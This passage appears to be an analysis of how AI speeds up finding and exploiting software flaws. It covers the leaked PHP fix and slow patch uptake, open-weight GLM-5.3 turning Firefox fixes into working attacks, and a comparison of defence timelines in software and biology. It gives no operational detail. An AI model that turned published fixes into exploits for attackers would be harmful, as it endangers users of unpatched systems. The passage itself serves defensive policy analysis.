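AI-assisted searches can give teams like this far more reports than they can handle. OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits run a programme, Patch the Planet, to help them. In its first week, engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 reports of problems to 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

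Warning people about a flaw also helps attackers. The PHP Foundation gave 18 hours' notice of its fix so that website owners could get ready. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that someone accidentally released a video of the attack more than 12 hours before the fix was due, and that a security company then published its own version of the fix six hours early. Attackers could use both to work out what was wrong.

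Even without a leak, attackers can learn from every fix where the flaw was. Anthropic concludes that AI makes the time between a fix's release and its installation much more dangerous. This no longer applies only to closed models. Epoch AI found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that by 30 October, nine days after the fixes were released, 12.4 million web services had moved to a secure version of PHP and 29.6 million had not. Updates slowed from about 2 million a day in the first five days to less than 1 million a day in the next four. About 24 million of the remaining services ran versions that the PHP Foundation no longer maintains. The 29.6 million figure probably overstates how many services were still at risk, because some systems install the fix without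 changing the version number they display.

Yet the known damage was small. Attackers took control of 25 firewalls and servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, but two weeks after the fixes nobody had confirmed a mass break-in, according to @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026). An attacker has to adapt the attack to each type of server. The security company Hacktron found in *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* that frontier models could do this in hours, while the open-weight models it tested couldn't do it at all. The adaptation period for this skill may therefore not have ended by October, although GLM-5.3's success with Firefox suggests that it had already ended for a similar skill.

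### Software and biology

In software, a slow takeoff probably helps defenders more than attackers if defenders get the best models first. A company that fixes a flaw removes it from every system that installs the update, and Mozilla can send a Firefox update to hundreds of millions of users. According to The Next Web, Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw, and that this advantage will shrink as AI makes flaws easy for everyone to find.

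UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026) reports that Altman no longer thinks people will be able to fix every bug, and that a senior security official at Anthropic doubts there will be time to patch critical infrastructure. Reuters's *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* includes a calmer view from Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used file-transfer tool curl. He said the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit.

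The benefit of a few extra months depends largely on who maintains the software. The extra time could do a lot to protect a browser that updates itself, but little to protect a server that nobody has updated for five years. Attackers have more opportunities to exploit such servers the longer takeoff lasts, unless somebody replaces them.

Biological threats are harder to defend against because people can't install an update against a new virus. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. An adaptation period of four to seven months would be too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Defenders can start on some measures before they know which virus to expect, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, improving ventilation and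 building vaccine factories, but these can take years.

The difficulty of laboratory work gives defenders some extra time. An attacker with a capable model still needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and the trial suggests that AI had not removed those obstacles by mid-2025. But nobody has measured how long the obstacles will last as models improve, or how far open-weight models lag behind in helping with real laboratory work.

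Slower progress before open-weight models gain a dangerous biological skill could help defenders even more than it does in software, because the most important biodefence projects take years. After such a model is released, slower progress probably helps attackers more until the defences are ready, because attackers can keep the model permanently and use the time to acquire the skills and equipment they lack.
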